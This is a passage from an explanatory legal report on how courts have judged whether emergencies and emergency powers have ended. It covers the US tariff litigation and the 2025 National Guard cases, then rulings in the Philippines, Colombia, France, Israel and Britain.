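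The trade and drug emergency declarations still have uses. Trump used IEEPA to end the duty exemption for parcels worth up to $800, and Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the Court of International Trade has since allowed this. A president could also use the same declarations to block some imports, because the Supreme Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate importation.

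The emergencies survived, but that hardly mattered to the importers, because the Court had held that the president never had the power to impose these tariffs. They could therefore seek refunds of everything they had paid since the first day, whereas proof that the emergency had ended would have entitled them only to what they paid after the end date. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) put total refunds at $166 billion and reported in November that lawyers for a class of importers had asked for automatic repayment to everyone eligible.

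### The replacement tariff and the wrong kind of deficit

On February 20 Trump announced that he would replace the tariffs with a 10 percent duty on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The duty took effect on February 24. Section 122, which no president had used before, allows duties of up to 15 percent for 150 days, after which only Congress can extend them. It does not require a declared national emergency, but it works much like an emergency power because the president may use it only when "fundamental international payments problems" require import restrictions to deal with "large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits".

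Congress wrote those words with the crisis of 1971 in mind. A country's balance of payments records its transactions with the rest of the world, including trade, investment income and loans. In 1971 governments still fixed their exchange rates, and the United States had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold. If more dollars flowed out than foreigners wanted to hold, the country could run short of gold. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* (2026) traces the statute to the strains on that system. Exchange rates between the main currencies have floated since 1973, so a deficit no longer drains the country's reserves in the same way.

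Trump's proclamation relied on present-day figures. According to the law firm Dorsey, the government cited persistent trade deficits, deficits in income and in the current account (the broadest measure of trade and income), and the fact that foreigners own more assets in the United States than Americans own abroad. The dispute was over whether any of these is a balance-of-payments deficit. According to the TaxProf Blog (2026), commentators disagreed from the start, and some thought no such deficit existed. In modern accounting, the payments balance overall because money that leaves the country to pay for imports returns as foreign investment or loans.

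Official opinion had been just as divided. According to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), the trade court's 2025 decision described trade deficits as one of the main balance-of-payments deficits and said that tariffs aimed at them "fit under Section 122". The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Initial thoughts on V.O.S. Selections v. U.S* (2025) observed that this could give the administration a roadmap. But the Justice Department was arguing on appeal that Section 122 did not obviously apply, because trade deficits differ from balance-of-payments deficits. By the following spring, the government had adopted the trade court's earlier view, which the court itself would soon reject.

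Twenty-four states and two importers challenged the new duty, according to Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026). A different panel of the Court of International Trade ruled for the importers on May 7, 2026, by two votes to one. Judges Mark Barnett and Claire Kelly held that "balance-of-payments deficits" kept the meaning it had when Congress passed the Act. The law firm Barnes Richardson explains that they drew that meaning from the monetary conditions of the early 1970s. Under that meaning, the trade and current account deficits the president had cited did not qualify.

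Judge Timothy Stanceu dissented. He read the statute as broad enough to cover a trade deficit, according to Honigman's *Court of International Trade Holds That Section 122 Tariffs Are Impermissible*. HSF Kramer, another law firm, adds that he would have let the president rely on modern economic indicators and thought the majority had tied the law too closely to the ideas of 1974. He also objected to the court deciding the case at that stage.

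Nobody disputed that the trade deficit existed, but the majority decided that it was the wrong kind of deficit. Its size was therefore irrelevant, and the majority did not have to find that American payments were healthy. On Stanceu's reading, a court might still have had to consider the harder question of whether the deficits were "large and serious".

The majority observed that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the main federal agency for economic statistics, no longer measures these deficits as it did in the 1970s (Roll Call, 2026). Under the majority's reading, a president who wanted to use Section 122 lawfully might therefore have no official figure to cite. The same problem could arise at the end of an emergency. If a law let the government keep a power until a particular figure improved, and the agency stopped publishing that figure, nobody could show that the emergency was over. The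 vacancy rate in New York's rent law is a better test because a city can count its empty apartments again.

### The tariff expires before the appeal

The May ruling had little immediate effect. The judges held that most of the states had no standing to sue, and they protected only the two importers and the State of Washington, so all other importers kept paying the tariffs. The government appealed the next day, and the Federal Circuit soon suspended the order for a short time. On June 11 it stayed the order pending appeal, finding that the government was likely to succeed, as ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reports.

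The appeals court wrote that the trade court's reading of Section 122 "may be incorrect", according to the Metals Service Center Institute, a trade association. It also accepted that losing the revenue would cause the government irreparable harm. A stay rests on a prediction made before full argument, so the court can still rule for the importers, but for now the stay makes the May decision a weak precedent.

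The duty expired on July 24, when the 150 days ran out, before any court had issued a final ruling on the president's disputed reading of the law. Nobody had to show that the deficits had shrunk. Trump turned to other trade laws for later tariffs. The trade-deficit emergency, however, continues, and he can renew it each year.

The appeal was still pending in early December. The two importers have urged the Federal Circuit to uphold the May ruling, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*. On December 2 two other companies, including the food importer FFF Associates, filed a proposed class action for businesses that had paid the duty. According to their complaint, the government still holds more than $31 billion from the duty (James 2026, *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*). The companies also want the court to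 delay the final customs calculations, after which importers may find it harder to recover money.

The tariff has ended, but these refund claims still depend on the legal question, so the case need not become moot as the Venezuelans' appeal in Texas did.

### Ruling on the power, the condition and the facts

In *Learning Resources* the Court decided what the power includes. In the Section 122 case the trade court decided what a condition means. Neither court had to decide whether a correctly defined condition was met, though a challenger who says that an emergency has ended usually needs a judge to do so. The differences affect the evidence a court needs and what the government can do if it loses:

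| What the court decides | What it mainly relies on | What the government can do after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the power includes the measure | The text and history of the statute | Use another statute or ask Congress for the power |
| What the condition means | The text and history, and the ground the government gave | Act again if it can show facts of the right kind |
| Whether the condition is met | Evidence about the facts | Act again if the facts change |

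Judges have good reasons to decide first which powers the statute grants. They can do so without secret evidence or economic forecasts. Their ruling also applies to every later emergency under the same law, so no president can now use IEEPA to impose tariffs, however grave the threat.

But a challenger can't always win by arguing that the statute doesn't grant the power the government used. IEEPA expressly lets the government block property, so a company whose account has been frozen under it can't make that argument. If the original threat was real but has since faded, the company has to argue that the facts no longer support an emergency.

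A court can sometimes settle a case by defining the required condition, without much evidence. Barnett and Kelly rejected the tariff by defining the deficit, much as the Fifth Circuit panel had rejected the Venezuelan removals by defining an invasion. A judge could do the same when deciding whether an emergency has ended. If a statute allowed a power only during "active hostilities", and the government admitted that the shooting had stopped but pointed to continuing tension, the court could rule against it by deciding that tension does not count as hostilities. If the government insisted that the shooting continued, the court would have to determine whether that was true. Judges faced that kind of factual dispute about conditions in American cities in the 2025 National Guard cases.

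## When has a US court found that the conditions no longer held?

In December 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered President Trump to return control of California's National Guard troops to the state. An appeals court had already held that Trump probably acted lawfully when he took control of them in June, during violent protests in Los Angeles. The judge had to decide whether the statute still allowed federal control in August and October, when the administration renewed it for some of the troops even though the city was calm by then.

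### The first call-up

The National Guard consists mainly of part-time soldiers whom state governors normally command. A federal statute, Section 12406 of Title 10, lets the president call them into federal service "whenever" one of these conditions holds:

- A foreign nation invades the United States, or there is a danger that it will.
- There is a rebellion against the federal government, or a danger of one.
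- The president "is unable with the regular forces to execute" federal law.

Immigration raids in Los Angeles on June 6, 2025, set off several days of protest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) that some protesters threw concrete at federal officers and rammed a garage gate with dumpsters. On June 7, President Trump called up at least 2,000 National Guard members for 60 days. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added 2,000 more from California for the same length of time. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state sued.

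On June 12, Judge Charles Breyer ruled for California. He found no rebellion, and he reasoned that the president was not "unable" to enforce immigration law while officers were still making arrests. He contrasted Los Angeles with the postal strike of 1970, which had paralyzed the mail. A week later the Ninth Circuit suspended his order.

### "A range of honest judgment"

On appeal, the government first argued that no court could review the call-up. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the political question doctrine did not apply because the president's power came from a statute, not directly from the Constitution. The statute also listed conditions without making the president the only judge of them.

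But the judges thought that *Martin v. Mott*, the militia case of 1827, still required them to defer heavily to the president, because Section 12406 descends from the law in that case and Congress had kept much of the wording. They acknowledged that on the text alone they might have reviewed the president's findings like any other facts. They asked instead whether the president had made a "colorable" assessment of the facts and the law, one within a "range of honest judgment". Colorable means plausible enough to take seriously, even if possibly wrong. The test is stricter than good faith but more lenient than reasonableness, and an obviously absurd decision would fail it.

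The phrase about honest judgment comes from *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), a case that the governor of Texas lost. He had declared martial law in the East Texas oil fields and used troops to limit production, although there was no uprising. The Supreme Court accepted that a governor has some latitude in putting down disorder, but held that courts decide whether he has exceeded it. *Sterling* therefore supports deference about how to deal with an emergency, but also a court's power to find that the emergency does not justify what the government did.

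The government initially won under this test. The Ninth Circuit read "unable" to cover serious interference with law enforcement as well as complete failure, but not minimal interference. It found that the violence of June 6 and 7 gave Trump a colorable basis for the call-up.

### The renewals

By the end of July, Hegseth had ordered most of the troops released. On August 5, the day before the first call-up expired, the administration ordered 300 of them to stay for another 90 days. On October 16, it extended their service again, to February 2, 2026, and sent 200 of them to Portland, Oregon.

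California challenged the August renewal on September 2, but Breyer put the request on hold because he was unsure whether he or the appeals court had jurisdiction. The jurisdictional question took two months to resolve. By the time he ruled on December 10, the August order had expired and the troops were serving under the October order.

The government now argued that a court could review only the initial call-up. Its lawyers confirmed at the hearing that if the call-up was valid, no court could ever review an extension. In the *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Breyer calls this position "shocking" because it would let a president use one lawful call-up to create a permanent police force out of state troops.

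Breyer relied first on the government's own documents. The August order stated that the units were "hereby called into federal service" under Section 12406, as a first call-up would. Each order had an end date, and a companion statute says that troops serve for the term the president specifies. No statute provides separately for extensions. Breyer also asked why the administration kept issuing new orders if the June memorandum was enough by itself.

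He then turned to the condition the government mainly relied on, that the president "is unable" to execute the laws. Congress wrote this condition in the present tense. It also allowed a call-up for a "danger" of invasion or rebellion, but left the word "danger" out of this third condition. Breyer concluded that the president must be unable to execute the laws at the time of each order, including a renewal. Eric Miller, a judge on the appeals panel, had raised the same point about the present tense at a hearing that autumn.

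Stephen Breyer had likewise treated the renewal of the Nicaragua emergency as a new declaration, but the Act he was applying requires no proof of continuing danger. Section 12406, by contrast, sets a condition for every call-up. Charles Breyer's approach is therefore most useful where a statute sets the same condition for a renewal as for the original order.

He also considered a call-up with no end date. If "the exigency is over" and the president will not return the troops, he wrote, the state may ask a court whether the conditions are still met. But both orders before him had end dates, so he did not need to decide the point, and his remark does not bind other judges.

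### The evidence about Los Angeles

California still had to show that the president had no colorable basis for the August and October orders. Most of the useful evidence came from the federal government itself:

| Evidence | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| After mid-June there were only a few immigration protests, often of a few dozen people, and the police needed no outside help | A Los Angeles police declaration |
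| No large protests in the area after June 19, and so no arrests from them | A California Highway Patrol declaration |
| No specific violent incident at federal buildings in the city between early June and October | A declaration by a federal building-security official |
| In August the Guard was helping with "zero" immigration operations in the field | Testimony at a trial that month |
| The force fell from about 4,000 to 300, with only about 100 left in Los Angeles after October | Defense Department orders and declarations |
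| The immigration mission had succeeded, with 4,481 arrests in the area since June 6 | An announcement by Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem |
| "The deployment has succeeded" | The government's brief |

Under such a lenient standard, a judge cannot easily prefer a police officer's view of the danger to the president's. Breyer did not have to, because the administration's actions were hard to reconcile with its claims. Its lawyers said there was still a danger of rebellion in Los Angeles, and he asked how 100 soldiers could be enough to deal with one. The administration also sent 200 of the remaining 300 soldiers to Oregon, which suggested that Los Angeles did not urgently need them.

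This makes the case a weaker guide to disputes in which the government behaves consistently. If the administration had kept all 4,000 troops in place and never claimed success, California would have had much less evidence.

The government pointed to some incidents. On July 10 a crowd had thrown rocks at federal officers during an operation at a cannabis farm in Camarillo, 50 miles away. In October a gang member threatened a federal inspector in Los Angeles, and a protester injured an officer's eyes with a laser. On December 1 a man threw two unlit Molotov cocktails at a federal building. Breyer accepted that these acts were dangerous or illegal, but found no sign that they had seriously impeded federal law enforcement or that the police could not handle them.

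California had a harder time answering the argument that Los Angeles was calm partly because the Guard was there. Breyer adopted the state's reply that a call-up is meant to end the emergency, so its success cannot prove that another emergency exists. Otherwise, the government could cite a deployment's success as grounds for extending it indefinitely.

This goes too far as a general rule, since some dangers do return when the protection ends. The troop numbers were a better answer, because the government had removed more than 90 percent of the force and the city had stayed quiet. On October 18, two days after the second renewal, at least 75,000 people joined a protest in Los Angeles, and the police managed with their normal resources. Breyer mentioned the protest but did not rely on it, because it happened after the orders he was reviewing.

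He also ruled against the government on a separate ground. The third condition is met only if the president cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces", which he took to mean the full-time military. California had about 160,000 active service members, and the government had not tried to show that they would have trouble handling a few dozen protesters.

### The government's best arguments

The statute sets no limit on how long the Guard may serve. A 1903 version had a nine-month limit, which Congress removed in 1908. Breyer agreed with the government that the president may choose the length of service, but said service could not continue indefinitely. He cited a 1908 congressional report in which the acting secretary of war said that Guard members would serve "until the necessity for their employment no longer exists".

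One official's statement is weak evidence of what Congress intended, and the statute's text supports California's position less here than on renewals. The text allows the president to *call* the Guard when a condition holds, but does not expressly require the condition to last as long as the service. A challenger to an open-ended call-up would therefore have a harder case than California had.

The government also warned of "judicial review on every day of the mission". Breyer replied that California had not flooded the court with challenges and that judges know how to deal with people who do. Reviewing renewals limits the problem further, because the government would renew a 90-day order only about four times a year. The objection is stronger against his remark about open-ended call-ups, because a state could claim on any day that the emergency had just ended.

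The government argued that reviewing military judgement would put judges in the chain of command. That concern has some force when soldiers are under fire or the evidence is about an enemy's plans. But in Los Angeles the disputed facts were the size and behaviour of crowds outside federal buildings, which the police could describe as well as the army could. Breyer noted that courts are most willing to review military action when it takes place at home.

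The order also left the president free to respond if the violence returned. California wanted Breyer to forbid any future call-up based on the same circumstances, but he refused because circumstances change. The state would have to return to court to challenge any new call-up.

### What happened on appeal

The government appealed the next day. On December 12 the Ninth Circuit temporarily let it keep formal command of the troops, but left in place the ban on deploying them in Los Angeles. Then the Supreme Court ruled on a similar call-up in Illinois.

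In October, Trump took control of 300 Illinois Guard members, over the governor's objection, to protect immigration officers around Chicago. A trial judge blocked the deployment, and the Seventh Circuit, the regional appeals court, held that the facts did not justify it even with substantial deference to the president. On December 23, in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to suspend the trial judge's order, relying mainly on its reading of the statute rather than on conditions in Chicago. It concluded that the statute's term "regular forces" probably means the military. The statute would then apply only where the military could lawfully enforce the law, and the government had not identified any authority for it to do so in Illinois.

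As in the tariff cases, the Court relied on the statute and did not have to assess the emergency. The government then gave up trying to keep the California troops and withdrew its request for a stay on December 30. The next day, the Ninth Circuit lifted the temporary stay it had granted. Trump announced the same day that he would abandon the contested deployments in California, Illinois and Oregon, according to *Newsom v. Trump*, a case history from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

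In January 2026 the government asked to drop its appeals against the June and December orders. California objected because it wanted a ruling that would guide other courts. The Ninth Circuit refused to let the government withdraw the appeals (Moore, 2026, *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*). The Venezuelans' appeal in Texas, by contrast, ended without a ruling.

On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the original call-up of the California National Guard in June 2025 was probably illegal. Somin (2026) reads the decision as confirming that courts can review such call-ups and owe the president only limited deference (*Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). The panel was split, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The governor's statement, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization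 of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), quotes the court's finding that the claim of a rebellion was not even a colorable assessment.

The ruling makes Breyer's December decision less important to California, which does not need to show that the power ran out if it can show that the power never existed. It is unclear whether the appeals court also ruled on the renewals. If it did not, the finding that conditions had changed remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge, who held only that California was likely to win.

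### Portland

Oregon obtained a firmer judgment. On September 28, 2025, Hegseth called up 200 Oregon Guard members for duty in Portland, where people had been protesting outside an immigration building. He described this as a further use of the June memorandum, which responded to events in Los Angeles but did not name any city.

Oregon was challenging a first call-up rather than a renewal, but the government wanted to rely on disorder in Portland that had peaked three months earlier, in June. Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the deployment on October 4. The next day the administration sent in California troops instead, and she blocked that deployment too.

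A Ninth Circuit panel sided with the government on October 20, applying the lenient standard from the Los Angeles case. Judge Susan Graber dissented, rejecting the government's suggestion that weeks of complete calm would not matter if there had been trouble earlier. A larger group of the court's judges then set aside the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case. One Ninth Circuit judge urged them to reconsider the "colorable" standard, arguing that the framers had closely linked the militia power to the Constitution's clause on protecting states against domestic violence.

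Meanwhile Immergut held a trial, and in November she permanently barred the deployment. She found that the president had no lawful basis for it, "even giving great deference" to his judgement. In a passage quoted in Breyer's order, she asked whether a president could justify sending troops to Portland in 2025 solely because of the unrest there in 2020. She acknowledged that an emergency can last longer than a single moment, but wrote that it is not "a ghost that continues to persist once it has passed".

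The larger group of judges never ruled, because the government asked to drop the appeal in February 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard*) and the court later agreed. Immergut's order remains in effect (The Corvallis Advocate, *At Least One Legal Fight Over Trump's National Guard Deployment in Portland*). Her order is a final judgment after a trial, which makes it stronger than Breyer's preliminary ruling, but no appeals court has endorsed its reasoning about past unrest.

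### Two rulings after the fighting had stopped

In two older and more famous decisions, the Supreme Court rejected a claim of military necessity. In both, it ruled after the war had ended, judging conditions during the war.

In October 1864 the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer it accused of conspiring against the Union, and a military commission sentenced him to hang. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), a year after the Confederate surrender, the Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to try him because he was a civilian and Indiana's ordinary courts had been open throughout. Justice David Davis wrote of martial law, "As necessity creates the rule, so it limits its duration". He also admitted that calm discussion of the question had been impossible during the war.

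*Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946) came from Hawaii, where the governor had declared martial law on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Military courts took over criminal trials. They convicted a stockbroker of embezzlement in 1942 and Duncan, a civilian shipyard worker, of assaulting two Marine guards in 1944. Trial judges later found that the civilian courts could have handled both cases if the army had not closed them. The Supreme Court freed both men by six votes to two, mainly on the ground that the law governing Hawaii did not allow military courts to replace civilian ones.

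Chief Justice Harlan Stone, who agreed with the result, wrote that "executive action is not proof of its own necessity". Breyer gave a similar answer to the argument that the Guard's success justified keeping it. Justice Harold Burton, dissenting, warned that judges in peacetime could easily underestimate how dangerous Hawaii's position had looked during the war.

Judges know from their own experience whether the ordinary courts are open, so this is an unusually convenient test of an emergency. But neither decision ended an emergency. President Roosevelt had ended martial law in Hawaii in October 1944, sixteen months before the Supreme Court ruled. Breyer and Immergut ruled while the troops were still under federal command, although the danger they had to assess was far smaller than a war.

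## How have courts in other countries answered requests to end an emergency?

In the California case, Judge Breyer had to infer from a statute's wording that he could ask whether the conditions for federal control still held. Some constitutions expressly give judges that task. People have also asked courts to end emergencies in countries that have no such provision.

### A 30-day deadline in the Philippines

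Ferdinand Marcos put the whole of the Philippines under martial law in September 1972 and kept it there for more than eight years. The Supreme Court had no settled view on whether it could question such decisions. According to Elamparo (2019), in *The Future of Martial Law and Habeas Corpus Cases*, the court ruled in 1905 and 1952 that it could not, in 1971 that it could, and in 1983 that it could not, before apparently reversing itself again that year.

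Under the 1987 Philippine constitution, a president may declare martial law only during an actual invasion or rebellion, when public safety requires it, and for no more than 60 days. The drafters removed "imminent danger" of rebellion as a ground because they thought presidents could abuse it. Congress can revoke the declaration, and the president cannot override it. Congress can also extend martial law at the president's request, but only if the invasion or rebellion "shall persist". Any citizen may ask the Supreme Court to review whether a declaration or an extension has a sufficient factual basis, and the Court must rule within 30 days of the filing.

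These rules remove several obstacles that American challengers face. The question is justiciable, challengers need not show that martial law has harmed them personally, and every extension needs current grounds. However, the Court has not always met the deadline. In December 2009, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo declared martial law in the province of Maguindanao after a massacre of 57 people, and withdrew it eight days later. The Court took until 2012 to dismiss the challenge as moot.

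The first ruling on the merits came in 2017. On May 23, fighters from the Maute group, flying the flag of Islamic State, attacked the southern city of Marawi. President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law across all of Mindanao, the country's second-largest island, and its neighbouring provinces. Members of Congress led by Edcel Lagman petitioned the Court on June 5. The judges heard three days of argument, held a closed session with the military, and ruled on July 4, one day before the deadline.

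In *Lagman vs. Medialdea* (2017), a majority of the Supreme Court of the Philippines rejected the government's argument that judges should ask only whether the president had gravely abused his discretion, but its own test was also lenient. The president needs probable cause, meaning evidence that a rebellion is more likely than not. The Court asks whether the facts he had were sufficient, not whether they were accurate, and it does not investigate for itself. It also does not consider events after the declaration, which it leaves to Congress.

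Lagman's group had challenged five items in the president's report. One was the claim that gunmen had overrun a hospital. The hospital's head had told reporters that they brought in a wounded comrade but did not overrun the building. The majority treated the news reports as hearsay and held that the rest of the report was enough to justify martial law even if those five items were false. It also let Duterte decide how much of the country martial law should cover.

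The vote was 11 to 4. Justice Marvic Leonen would have struck down the whole declaration, mainly because he thought the attackers had committed terrorism, not rebellion. The other three dissenters accepted martial law in a smaller area, and Justice Antonio Carpio would have confined it to Marawi. Chief Justice Maria Lourdes Sereno complained that the majority had allowed martial law even on Camiguin, an island free of rebels.

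The leniency is easier to defend here than later, because the siege was still going on when the Court ruled and 418 people had died.

### "The termination of a rebellion is a matter of fact"

Congress extended martial law to the end of 2017, and nobody challenged that extension. On October 17 Duterte announced the liberation of Marawi, but in December he asked for another year of martial law, and Congress agreed. Four groups of petitioners then argued that the rebellion was over.

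In *Lagman vs. Pimentel III* (2018), the Supreme Court of the Philippines accepted that it could decide whether a rebellion had ended. It held that this is a matter of fact, so neither the president's announcement nor the court's own 2017 ruling settled it. The court then found that the rebellion had persisted. According to the armed forces, the groups behind a siege had 137 members and 166 firearms left when it ended, but had since recruited about 400 more people, with 48 foreign fighters as instructors. That made them more than half the size of the force of 1,010 that the army had taken five months to defeat.

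Breyer used the American government's claims of success in Los Angeles against it. The Philippine judges gave such claims much less weight. If these figures are right, the judges had a reason to, since a defeated group can rebuild in two months. However, every figure came from the military. The Court remarked that nobody had challenged the reliability of the military's briefing, but the petitioners had no intelligence service to help them challenge it.

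The petitioners had two good points. By the military's own count, rebels controlled only 537 of Mindanao's 8,813 villages and urban districts, about 6 percent. The petitioners also said that the chief of the armed forces could not name, at the hearing, the martial law powers his troops had used. They asked the Court to test whether martial law was proportionate to the threat and suited to dealing with it, but the majority refused to add tests that the constitution does not contain.

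The majority also let the government cite a new danger to justify the extension. In May 2017 Duterte had not mentioned the New People's Army, a communist force that has fought the state for decades, because peace talks with it were under way. The talks collapsed in November, and the government then cited the communists as a ground for the extension. If an extension can rest on a different rebellion from the one that prompted martial law, defeating the first rebels does not end martial law.

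This time the vote was 10 to 5. Justice Francis Jardeleza, who had sided with the government in 2017, wrote in dissent that the new case had made him see the "mischief" of deferring to the president on public safety. He could see no difference between extending martial law because rebels were capable of attacking and declaring it because of imminent danger, which the constitution's drafters had removed as a ground. Elamparo, a lawyer on the Court's staff, also criticizes the majority for repeating its 2017 remark that a president who must act quickly cannot be precise, although the government had by then had more than six months to collect evidence.

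The Philippine Supreme Court called its own judgment "transitory" and said that any citizen could petition again if the need for martial law ended and neither the president nor Congress lifted it. A future challenger there would therefore not have to wait for the next renewal, whereas one in the United States might have to.

In February 2019 the judges upheld a third extension of martial law by nine votes to four (Patag, 2019, *SC upholds 3rd martial law extension*). It lapsed at the end of that year, when Duterte did not seek a fourth extension.

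### Automatic review in Colombia

South Africa's constitution also expressly lets any competent court decide whether a declaration or extension of a state of emergency is valid (section 37(3)). Colombia goes further by requiring the president to send every emergency decree to the Constitutional Court, which reviews it even if nobody sues.

On December 22, 2025, Colombian President Gustavo Petro declared an economic and social emergency for 30 days. Such a declaration lets the president issue decrees with the force of law, including ones that impose temporary taxes. Congress had just rejected a finance bill to raise 16.3 trillion pesos for 2026, after rejecting a similar one for 2025. Petro's decree cited those rejections and seven other causes of a fiscal crisis, including flood damage, unpaid court judgments and a shortage of cash in the treasury.

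The judges asked for evidence in mid-January and heard from ten outside experts, several of them former finance ministers. On January 29 they suspended the decree until they could rule on it. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Comunicado 01* (2026) lists Héctor Carvajal and Vladimir Fernández as dissenters. Colombia One's *Colombia's Constitutional Court Temporarily Halts Petro's Economic Emergency* (2026) cites press reports that the Court had never before suspended a decree of this kind.

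It struck the decree down on April 9. Under the constitution, an economic emergency must arise from new events, which the Court takes to mean events that are sudden, extraordinary and unforeseeable. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026) applies that test to the president's eight grounds one at a time:

- The government said it needed money to obey a court order on health funding. The order dated from 2012 and enforced a judgment of 2008.
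- A legislature may always reject a finance bill, so its refusal was foreseeable.
- The government had itself declared a national disaster over the climate in 2024, so it knew about the risk of floods.
- Worsening public security was a matter for a different kind of emergency, which the constitution calls internal commotion.
- The claim about the treasury's cash was general and speculative. One expert, Hugo Palacios Mejía, said that cash had been short around August but that reports for January showed a marked improvement after new loans.

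The judges rejected the other three grounds, which concerned unpaid judgments, overdue bills and limits on borrowing, because these problems had built up gradually or were already known. Because they found no qualifying event, they did not consider how serious the crisis was or whether ordinary powers could have dealt with it.

The vote was 6 to 2, and the ruling left a budget gap with no clear way to close it, according to The Rio Times (2026). Petro replied that "they want to strangle us because we are a different government". The Corte Constitucional de Colombia later struck down Decree 1474, which the government had issued under the emergency, because the decree no longer had a legal basis.

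The Court's suspension came about a week after the 30 days had run out, so it did not shorten the emergency, but it did stop measures that could have outlasted the emergency.

The Colombian judges' test excludes chronic problems, which are the least likely to have a recognizable end. This makes it relevant to ending emergencies, although the judges were not asked whether one had ended. Under their test, the 2025 American declaration of an emergency over the trade deficit would probably have failed at the start, because the president's own order called the deficit persistent.

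### France: a single judge and an obvious breach

In France, claimants had to use a general procedure, the *référé-liberté*. It allows a single judge of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to act within days if the claimant shows that the government is committing a serious and obviously illegal breach of a fundamental freedom.

The French government declared a state of emergency on November 8, 2005, during riots in the suburbs of many cities. Ten days later Parliament extended it for three months, but let the government end it sooner by decree. By early December the streets were much quieter, and a group of academics that included the law professor Frédéric Rolin asked the court to suspend the emergency or make President Jacques Chirac end it.

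On December 9 the judge rejected their request. He agreed that circumstances had changed considerably, but said violence could return when crowds gathered for the year-end holidays. Given the president's broad discretion, he saw no manifest illegality in waiting to end the emergency. This reason could at least be checked in January, once the holidays were over. Chirac ended the emergency by a decree of January 3, 2006, about seven weeks before it was due to expire. In the Conseil d'État's *M. A et M. B* (2006), the full court ruled on challenges to the original decrees more than two months after the emergency had ended.

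The claimants did establish one principle, that the emergency decree was not an "act of government", a category French law treats as too political for any court to review. Boiteau (2006) noted this in *Droit administratif*, a survey of that winter's decisions.

A harder case followed the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, in which gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people. The government declared an emergency that night, and Parliament extended it to late February. In January the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, asked the court to suspend the emergency, order President François Hollande to end it, or at least make him reconsider whether it was still necessary. *Suspendre ou ne pas suspendre l'état d'urgence, telle est la question* (2016), a legal commentary, records that 450 academics supported the application.

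The League argued that the imminent danger had passed and that the emergency measures had achieved their purpose. The interior minister replied that the court could not consider suspending the emergency or ordering the president to end it, according to the order of the Conseil d'État (2016). On January 27 the judge ruled that he could not suspend the emergency itself, because Parliament had extended it by statute, but that he could check whether the president's failure to end it early was manifestly illegal. He found that it was not, citing further attacks in France and abroad and plots that the police had foiled.

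Parliament kept extending this emergency until November 1, 2017. As it ended, Parliament passed a statute that moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. The 2016 order was reasonable, since the attacks continued. But a judge who has a few days and looks only for obvious errors will rarely find that a terrorist threat has passed, because no government can show that nobody is planning an attack.

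### Thirteen years before Israel's High Court

Israel has been in a state of emergency since its founding in 1948. One of its Basic Laws, which serve as the country's constitution, now limits a declaration of emergency to a year but lets the Knesset, Israel's parliament, renew it. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court upholds state of emergency* reported in 2012 that the Knesset had renewed the declaration every year since the rule was introduced in 1992.

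In 1999, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked the High Court of Justice to cancel the country's declaration of a state of emergency. ACRI's *Supreme Court Rejects Petition to End Continual State of Emergency* (2012) explains that the declaration allowed the state to restrict labour rights, property and free expression in ways that would otherwise have been unconstitutional. Several statutes, including one on detention without trial, applied only while an emergency was in force. Cancelling the declaration would have made all of them inoperative at once, whether or not they related to war.

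The government responded by offering to separate those laws from the emergency. While the petition was pending, officials had to keep updating the judges on their progress in amending old laws or replacing them with permanent ones. In May 2012 the judges dismissed the case. According to the abstract of the Supreme Court of Israel's *Association for Civil Rights in Israel v. Knesset* (2012), they held that the petition had "exhausted its purpose" although the work was unfinished, and that the state should have the chance to complete the legislation that the petition had helped to advance. Glickman reported that Justice Elyakim Rubinstein observed that Israel was an active democracy but that the threats to its existence remained.

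ACRI obtained some of the reform it wanted without a court order. The open case gave officials a reason to review laws they might otherwise have left alone. The dismissal removed that pressure before they had finished, and the Knesset kept renewing the declaration.

It is also debatable how much this kind of reform helps. A permanent statute has to pass through the legislature on its merits, and once no law depends on the emergency, nobody has a practical reason to prolong it. But a restriction that moves into permanent law no longer has even a nominal end date. The US Senate committee of the 1970s faced the same problem with agencies that wanted to keep their emergency authority.

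### Britain's emergency and Lord Hoffmann

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights during a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain was the only state to do so. Parliament allowed the home secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if the government could not deport them. Officials held several of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

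Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the detainees' appeal in *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). Eight accepted that there was an emergency, some with misgivings. Lord Bingham called the question largely political and said courts should give great weight to the views of ministers and Parliament. A special tribunal had heard secret evidence, but the government did not ask the nine judges to read it.

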